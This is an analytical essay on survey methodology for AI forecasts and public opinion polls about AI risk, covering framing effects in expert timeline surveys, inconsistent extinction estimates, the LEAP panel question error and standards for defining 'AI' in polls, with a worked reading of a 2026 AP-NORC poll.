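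Researchers in the survey also estimated how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. At the same pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. Both HLMI and FAOL depend on the slowest area, so this figure doesn't show which forecast is more sensible, even though it is much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 forecast for FAOL.

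### Which date gets reported

People who cite a date from the survey mostly choose the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey, seven of which gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the date for HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only the date for FAOL. Those six left out that a similar question had produced a date 69 years later.

Adamczewski therefore recommends combining the two sets of answers with equal weight. With this and some smaller changes in method, the median forecast gives a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining the answers makes sense if the two questions are about the same event, since neither wording is obviously better. If respondents understood them as different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either, much as a headline figure that mixes opinions of chatbots with opinions of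 future machines doesn't measure either opinion. Adamczewski points out that AI Impacts already combines answers to differently framed questions, but those questions share the same definition.

The survey used two framings to ask for dates. Half of the researchers estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within fixed periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers, which separately give dates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

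This is a framing effect in the strict sense, because both groups read the same definition of HLMI. The vagueness of "every task" doesn't explain it, since Adamczewski found the same pattern for retail salespeople, a familiar occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know which format gives more accurate forecasts. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, a smaller difference than the one between formats.

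### Three ways to ask about extinction

Each researcher also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table gives the results for 2023.

| What causes the outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
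| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The first two medians look incoherent. If people go extinct because they can't control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused their extinction. Extinction from loss of control therefore can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, but its median was twice as high.

Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. But the groups were random, so if every researcher considered the narrower outcome no more likely than the broader one, the median forecast for the narrower outcome should also be no higher, apart from chance.

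The answers to the two versions differ less than their medians do. People tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other once half the group answers 10% or more. That share was 47% for the broad version and 51% for the narrow one, a gap that could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.07). The gap between the means is harder to attribute to chance (*p* ≈ 0.007), and the 2022 survey, with far fewer respondents, produced the same two medians and a similar gap between the means. The forecasts are therefore probably inconsistent, but only mildly.

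Naming a cause may make an outcome easier to imagine and so seem more likely than the same outcome from any cause, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. But some researchers may have read the narrower question as asking what would happen *if* people couldn't control AI, in which case a higher probability is coherent. Cognitive interviews could show how common this reading is. AI Impacts had people talk through draft questions aloud, but it hasn't published what they said about this one.

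Adding the 100-year limit lowered the mean and the share who gave at least 10%, as it should. The median was still 5%, which again shows that a median of round numbers can stay the same even when the forecasts differ.

A larger inconsistency has attracted less attention. Assuming that HLMI would exist, nearly all respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". On average they gave the worst category 9%, compared with the 16.2% that researchers gave to extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, though the median was 5% for both. One would expect the worst category to have the higher average, because "extremely bad" seems at least as broad and respondents were assuming that very powerful AI would exist. They may have given the worst outcome less because their five numbers had to add up to 100%,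 or some researchers may consider disempowerment bad but not extremely bad.

Grace rightly argues that a median of at least 5% across all these versions makes the result robust, but the outcome being forecast is broader than extinction. Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments. A headline about a "5% risk of extinction" therefore goes beyond what the researchers claimed.

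"Disempowerment" is particularly open to interpretation. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields attending a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One said they wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if present-day humans were gone. Another asked how much control most people have over their lives even now. A third put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad in itself. AI researchers who seldom think about the subject probably differ over the term's meaning at least as much as these specialists do.

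### An extra example and a list of odds

Changing a definition doesn't always change the answers. AI Impacts also asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, which it defined as research aimed mainly at minimizing the potential risks of AI. One randomly assigned group read four examples of this research, including making algorithms easier to interpret and studying long-term existential risks. The other group also read a fifth example, finding and reducing bias in AI models.

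The extra example made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.56). With 1,329 people in the two groups combined, the survey would probably have detected an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations, so a large effect is very unlikely. Overall, 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority. But both versions used the same broad definition, which already covers bias among other risks. Researchers might still answer differently if "safety research" meant only work on bias, or only work on extinction.

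A study of the public found a far larger effect, which has little to do with what people mean by "AI". *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists debated threats to humanity with superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting competitions. Alongside it, the researchers surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

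In a follow-up, people from the same sample first read examples of known odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. They then gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

The same change of method lowered the median for extinction from *any* cause from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The estimate for AI fell by a similar factor, so its share of the total changed little, from 40% to about half. If the examples had changed what people meant by "AI", the two estimates should have moved very differently. The examples and the "1 in X" format changed together, so the follow-up can't show which mattered more.

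Nobody appears to have tried this experiment on AI researchers. Grace and colleagues think that expertise and mathematical training might reduce the effect. Grace adds that someone who believes the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good reply to the idea that researchers are rounding up tiny numbers, but a weaker one to the idea that they have no firm number in mind and are influenced by the answer format, as the graduates seem to have been. It is also unclear which of the graduates' answers was closer to what they believed, since a list that includes lightning deaths could lower estimates and a percentage scale could raise them.

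### Forecasting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Over 300 experts take part, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies, along with 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's summary of the first results, originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days.

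The experts had instead predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid", rather than "moderate" or "slow", as the best description of AI progress when asked in 2030. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the text to read that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

The correction matters because a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why with an invented expert. Suppose she sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. She should predict an average share of

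0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 36%.

We can also use this calculation to infer an expert's probability of rapid progress from the share she predicts. If an expert with the same view of the panel predicts a share of 23%, the probability *q* that she gives to rapid progress satisfies 90*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 23, so *q* is about 4%. An expert who trusts the panel to be unanimous and correct could predict the same share while giving rapid progress a probability of 23%.

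It is also unclear which question the experts thought they were answering. The question ran to three and a half pages, including descriptions of the three scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted having misread it. The institute asked it this way because in 2030 it can check how the panelists voted and score each forecast, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was "rapid". It also said that the error didn't affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepts that one question out of 18 doesn't discredit the rest. But a question that is easy to score can still be a poor measure of what experts believe about AI. titotal suggests asking for both the probability and the vote.

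The Forecasting Research Institute used the panel's judgment again when it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

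The 2050 date applies only if the panel agrees before 2100. It is easy to misread, partly because a heading in the institute's article omits this condition. Taking the medians at face value, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 50 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the unconditional date is around 2057. This date is approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers.

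### One name, several kinds of AI

Surveys that use the same name for future AI may define it differently. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, also asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence", and the median respondent gave it a 50% chance by around 2040–2050. AI Impacts' estimate of 2047, made a decade later, falls in the same range, but the shared name isn't enough to show that experts' expectations stayed the same. Zhang and Dafoe, for example, used the term in 2018 for machines that only had to beat the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks.

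Definitions of AGI vary at least as much. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median year of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. The table compares what machines must be able to do in each recent survey.

| Survey | Required ability | Date of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 (HLMI) | every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (FAOL) | every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
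| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | over 90% of jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2033 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a top-10% professional and at up to five times the cost of human labor | 2050, if most panelists agree before 2100 |

The safety leaders' definition closely resembles FAOL. It concerns whole jobs, requires machines to be better and cheaper, and includes the instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. Yet its median date is 83 years earlier than FAOL's. Requiring 90% of jobs instead of every occupation could account for many of those years, because it leaves out the occupations that are hardest to automate, which delay FAOL. The later survey also followed more than two years of rapid progress in AI.

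The surveys also sampled different people. The safety leaders were attending a summit on existential risk, and someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to build a career around its dangers. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach from six leading conferences and journals, and kept its description of the topic vague to avoid attracting mainly people who worry about AI. Nobody can say how much of the 83-year difference is due to the definition, the date or the sample, because all three differed.

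The comparison with LEAP is more informative because the two surveys were only two or three months apart. The safety leaders' date was 17 years earlier than LEAP's, even though their definition includes physical work and LEAP's does not. Including physical work should have made their date later, as several of them pointed out. One estimated that a question limited to computer jobs would have made it one to three years earlier.

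Other parts of LEAP's definition could make its date later. The system must be commercially available and must master every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas the safety leaders could ignore the hardest tenth of jobs. LEAP's experts also had to consider when most of their fellow panelists would agree that AGI existed. Two other features could make the date earlier. The system could still qualify if it cost five times as much as a human worker, and the date excludes any future in which agreement comes after 2100. Because these differences could move the date either way, the different choice of experts probably explains a good part of the 17-year gap.

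Even the institute's article describes AGI in two ways. In the main text, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, while a footnote refers to "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone who relies on the footnote will think the experts were forecasting a more capable system than the main text describes.

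## Standards for writing and reading polls on AI risk

LEAP's experts had several pages of scenarios to read before making a forecast, but many polls of the public use the word "AI" without explaining it, some of them on purpose. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, which Google and Ipsos carried out in July 2019. The researchers left AI undefined to reflect real-world settings more accurately. People usually come across the word without a definition, in news stories, advertisements and speeches, so their answers to a question that doesn't define it may be a better guide to how they will react there.

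They also had some evidence that a definition would make little difference. In a 2018 pilot with 1,300 Americans, one version of the survey defined AI and another didn't, and answers to later questions were similar. This comes close to the missing test of a neutral definition, but the only account of it is a one-sentence footnote with no figures. If half the sample got each version, the pilot could easily have missed a difference of less than about 8 percentage points. It also took place four years before ChatGPT, when fewer people had a particular product in mind that a definition could displace.

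*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* treats differing interpretations as part of the opinion it measures, although it does define some terms. On this view, if someone reads "AI" and thinks of the Terminator, that is part of what AI means to them rather than a mistake, and a definition that excluded it would also exclude some of their opinion.

The case for defining unclear words rests largely on older studies of factual questions. In *How Unclear Terms Affect Survey Data* (1992), Floyd Fowler rewrote health survey questions whose key words people had understood differently, and the results changed. One question asked how many days a week people had butter. More people said they never had butter once the question excluded margarine.

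Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad ran a stricter test in 1997, in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?* They gave people descriptions of invented lives and had interviewers ask about them using questions from government surveys, so the researchers knew the right answers. In one awkward case, the question was about buying household furniture, which officially didn't include lamps, and the person described had bought a floor lamp. People answered 28% of the awkward cases correctly when interviewers could only repeat the question, and 87% when interviewers could explain the official definitions, but the interviews with explanations took about three times as long.

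These results apply fairly directly to questions about whether people use AI. Someone who counts only chatbots may say no, even though AI chooses the videos they watch. The results apply less well to questions about risk, which have no official right answer, so a pollster can find out whether a definition of AI changed people's answers, but not whether it made them more accurate.

### When to define AI

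A politician who wants to know how voters will react to the word "AI" in a speech should leave the word undefined in the poll, because voters will hear it undefined in the speech too. The topline *P* measures the public mood this politician is interested in, even though respondents mean different things by "AI". Those different meanings cause an error only if someone uses *P* to say what people think of chatbots, or of machines that outperform people at everything.

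A legislator needs a definition of AI, because a law has to cover some systems and leave out others. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans supported requiring companies that develop AI systems to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. That is strong evidence that people want some regulation, but it doesn't show whether they want standards for route planners and spelling checkers or only for the most powerful models. Supporters may disagree about this.

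Forecasting questions need the most exact definitions, because otherwise nobody can check later whether the event happened. The gap between the dates AI researchers predict for HLMI and FAOL shows how much wording can affect forecasts. But a long, exact question can also confuse people, as LEAP's did.

A single survey can serve several purposes if it asks about "AI" first and about defined systems afterwards. The reverse order would be a mistake, because people can't forget a definition they have just read.

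### Name the system, the period and the harm

A question about a specific risk should name the kind of AI, the period and the harm. This standard is based on evidence that answers vary widely with the kind of AI and with whose interests people consider, not on existing guidance. The case for naming a period is weaker, because changing the period made no clear difference when Zhang and Dafoe asked about jobs. But a risk "by 2040" is a different claim from a risk "ever", and only the dated claim can be checked against events in most respondents' lifetimes.

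The Quinnipiac University Poll partly meets this standard. Its question about whether "future AI systems" could threaten human survival specifies a harm and excludes current systems, but it doesn't specify a date or what the systems can do. In another question, 52% of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. A question about "the risk of AI" would have combined these worries, though the first calls for action against criminals and hostile states and the second for control over the machines.

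Pollsters can also name future systems by their capabilities. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. These terms distinguish between systems that would all be called "AI". But "superhuman" may sound alarming or far-fetched before respondents have considered what such a system would do, so a plain description of its abilities would be safer.

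A pollster who asks specific questions needs several to replace one broad question, and can't compare the answers with older results about "AI". Naming the cause of a harm can also make the harm seem more likely, as may have happened in AI researchers' forecasts of extinction. To limit this effect, a pollster could give the broad and specific questions to different random groups.

### Test the definition on part of the sample

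Since nobody knows how much a definition changes answers about AI risk, pollsters should give one to a random subset of respondents. This standard, too, is inferred from the evidence. For current AI, a list of uses and products like Gallup's is a reasonable definition to test. Follow-up questions about named systems can then help pollsters tell whether the definition clarified what "AI" meant or persuaded respondents to change their views.

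The main drawback of giving only some respondents a definition is lost precision. AP-NORC (2026), a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.9 points. If it had given a quarter of them a definition, the margin for the other three-quarters, who would supply the usual headline figure, would have risen only to about 3.3 points. But the margin for the difference between the two groups would have been about 6.7 points, so the poll could have missed a five-point shift caused by the definition.

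Splitting the sample in half would reduce the margin for the difference to about 5.8 points but raise the margin for the headline figure to 4.1. A pollster who runs regular surveys would do better to repeat the quarter-sample experiment. Combining four rounds would halve its margin for the difference to about 3.4 points, provided the effect of the definition stayed much the same.

### Ask people what they were picturing

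Respondents who are given a definition of AI may still think of something else, so some of them should also get an open-ended question about what they had in mind. It should come right after the question about risk, because having just written about ChatGPT, for example, could change how a person rates AI. Singer and Couper recommend including a few open-ended questions in ordinary surveys, and placing one immediately after a question about AI risk extends their advice.

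Researchers should also test the questions on people before the survey begins. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI and found that 38 lacked feedback from participants at the design stage. Eleven of the papers had no author from the countries they studied. Tahaei and colleagues worry mainly about Western assumptions in questions about ethics and values, and want researchers to design surveys together with the people they survey. Their advice also makes sense for the word "AI", since Gallup's first definition confused people in all four countries where it held interviews.

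A pollster who only wants to know *w_k*, the share of respondents with each referent in mind, can probe a random subsample. With 500 people, the pollster could estimate the share thinking of chatbots to within about 4 points if it was near the 29% that Pew found. But if 8% of the 500 thought of robots, the estimate of how many of them were worried would be based on only 40 people, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Pollsters who want *p_k*, the share worried under each referent, should therefore probe the whole sample.

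If a poll asks respondents to describe in their own words what they mean by "AI", somebody has to read and sort the answers, and some people will leave the box empty. A list of described machines takes less work, but respondents should be able to choose more than one or say that they had nothing definite in mind.

### Let people say that they don't know

Polls should offer "not sure" as an answer and ask whether respondents have heard of AI. Several pollsters already do one or the other, though the case for doing both rests on evidence rather than a formal rule. In the 2019 survey, Kelley and colleagues asked early on whether people had heard of AI, and gave those who hadn't a much shorter questionnaire. This spared them from guessing, but many of the results therefore describe only people who had heard of AI. A reporter who leaves this out will present those people's views as the views of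 the whole public.

In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) began a question with "You have probably heard of Artificial Intelligence or AI", then asked how much people felt they knew about it. Someone who had never heard of AI would presumably have been among the 19% who answered "hardly anything". This may affect few people in the United States, but a survey in poorer countries could group large numbers of people who know little about AI with people who don't know the word.

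Pollsters also need to report people who are unsure separately from people who don't answer. Pew Research Center (2026) does this in its June results for questions that offer everyone a "not sure" option. The "no answer" figure for those questions covers only people who skipped the question online or refused to answer by telephone. For other questions, it also includes people who said by telephone that they didn't know.

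When a poll offers a "not sure" option, some people with an opinion will choose it to save effort, which lowers the percentage for every other answer. This can also distort comparisons between groups, as it did for the oldest Americans in Pew's question about AI's effect on society. Pollsters can solve much of this problem with almost no extra work by publishing the results both with and without the "not sure" responses.

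### Keep the wording, but track the meaning

Dreksler and colleagues list a lack of high-quality tracking studies and too little use of validated measures among the critical gaps in research on public opinion of AI. A tracking study asks the same question repeatedly, which requires fixed wording. A recent example is Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two surveys of about 1,300 people each, one from February and March 2026 and one from June and July. It shows both sets of results under each repeated question and breaks them down by party, age and use of AI. The breakdown by use is particularly helpful because regular users of a chatbot may well be thinking of that chatbot when asked about AI.

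Even when the wording of a question stays fixed, each round of a tracking study should repeat the probe about what people were picturing, because the technology changes. In both April 2025 and March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked a question that described AI as "technology that enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do", with creating text, creating images and making decisions as examples. AI systems became much more capable in those eleven months, so respondents may have pictured different systems the second time. Repeating the probe goes beyond the published guidance.

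A fixed question eventually becomes outdated. A pollster who wants to replace it should ask a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new one in the same survey, so that readers can see how much of any jump comes from the wording. Each version then has a larger margin of error for that round, but that seems worth accepting to keep the trend readable.

### Publish everything respondents saw

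The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main US professional body for pollsters, expects its members to disclose the exact wording of questions and answer options, as well as any earlier material likely to have influenced the answers. In polls on AI, that material includes definitions, pictures, examples and previous questions about chatbots. Tahaei and colleagues found that the 44 AI survey papers they reviewed were inconsistent in what they disclosed. Fourteen claimed to have representative samples, for instance, but did not use the term consistently.

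Publishing a survey's questions and results takes little effort, though it exposes weak questions to criticism. Without Pew's published questionnaires, readers could not tell that in 2026 it dropped a definition of AI that had come just before its question about concern. Kelley and colleagues did not publish the figures from their pilot, which could have been valuable evidence on whether definitions matter.

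### Reading a poll from October 2026

An AP-NORC poll published shortly before the 2026 midterm elections shows how these standards apply. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. AP-NORC surveyed a panel of randomly recruited members between September 24 and 28.

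The headline is accurate. The margin of error is 2.9 points, so the true figure for all adults is probably between 61% and 67%, which supports "most". The support for "most Republicans" would be weaker, because their margin is 4.7 points and the range runs from about 49% to 59%. In the Associated Press's own report on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) sensibly write that "about half" of Republicans think so.

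Other polls also found majorities. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from February 2026. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes an earlier poll of registered voters that asked about the *use* of AI instead of its development. The table shows the percentages from all three polls.

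| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64 | 27 | 8 | about 1 |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| Fox News, earlier | about 60 | about 30 | 6 | about 4 |

The figures for "too fast" are close, but Pew offered "not sure" and AP-NORC apparently didn't, since its three answers add up to 99%. Excluding Pew's unsure respondents, 75% said "too quickly", well above AP-NORC's 64%. One explanation is that people who would have told Pew they weren't sure mostly told AP-NORC that the pace was about right or too slow. This is only a guess, because the polls were seven months apart and worded somewhat differently, but it suggests that AP-NORC's 8% for "too slow" is unreliable and that many of those people may not strongly want faster development.

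The gap between the parties is also uncertain. It was 22 points in AP-NORC's poll, but about four months earlier YouGov (2026) found a gap of only 5 points, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly. Politics could have widened the gap, because company leaders called for a slowdown in September and President Trump opposed one. But the polls also differ. AP-NORC counts people who lean toward a party as members of it, while YouGov reports independents separately. AP-NORC also asked about AI "in the U.S.", which may have made some Republicans think of competition with China.

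Age differences vary just as much. Ortutay and Sanders report more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over, Fox News found the opposite, and Pew found almost no difference on the pace of AI. A reporter should not write about a generation gap based on any one of these results.

AP-NORC's 64% also doesn't show what people think is moving too fast. The people Ortutay and Sanders interviewed had very different concerns. A truck driver in Minnesota pictured self-driving trucks running day and night, then brought up *The Terminator*. A science teacher in Utah uses AI to create assignments but worries about its effects on children. A woman in New Mexico feared that AI would make people lazy and lonely but said its speed didn't really bother her, so she could answer "about right" despite her worries.

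A rough calculation shows how little the topline says about any single kind of AI. Suppose 42% of respondents were thinking of chatbots and other generative AI, the combined share in Pew's list of first associations. If everyone else answered "too fast", the share *p* of this group who did so would have to satisfy

0.42*p* + 0.58 × 100 = 64,

so *p* would be about 14%. At the other extreme, all of them could have answered "too fast", and the rest of the sample would have made up the difference. Neither extreme is likely, but the 64% alone can't rule out either, so it would be wrong to report that most Americans think *chatbots* are developing too fast.

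News coverage can suggest a meaning for "AI" that the poll question did not specify. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a reprint of the Associated Press story, adds to its headline that 8 in 10 want AI kept under human control. Soon after giving the 64%, the story turns to the risk that powerful models could escape control and harm humanity. Readers may well conclude that the 64% were worried about this risk, but about as many people wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. "Keeping AI under human control" is also nearly as broad as "careful management", since it could mean anything from a doctor checking a diagnosis to a ban on superhuman machines.

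The AP-NORC poll also doesn't show what people want companies to do. That same month, the Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what US AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The total, 77%, is 13 points higher than the 64% who said "too fast" to AP-NORC. The phrase "powerful AI systems" may have made people think of more alarming machines, or people may have liked having two ways to ask for caution. The AP-NORC figure is a poor estimate of support for a slowdown, and a worse one of support for a pause.

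Before writing about the result, a reporter should look up the exact question in the topline document that AP-NORC publishes with its summary. The summary uses "too quickly" and "too slowly", but the Associated Press quotes the answers as "too fast" and "too slow". That difference is probably trivial here, but the reporter should also check the topline for a definition of AI and for any earlier question that might have influenced the answers.

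An accurate report could read: "Sixty-four percent of US adults think AI is developing too fast in the United States, 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow, according to an AP-NORC poll from late September. The question was about AI in general, not a particular system or danger." The report should not add that worry has eased since May, when 71% told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, because the two pollsters asked different questions.
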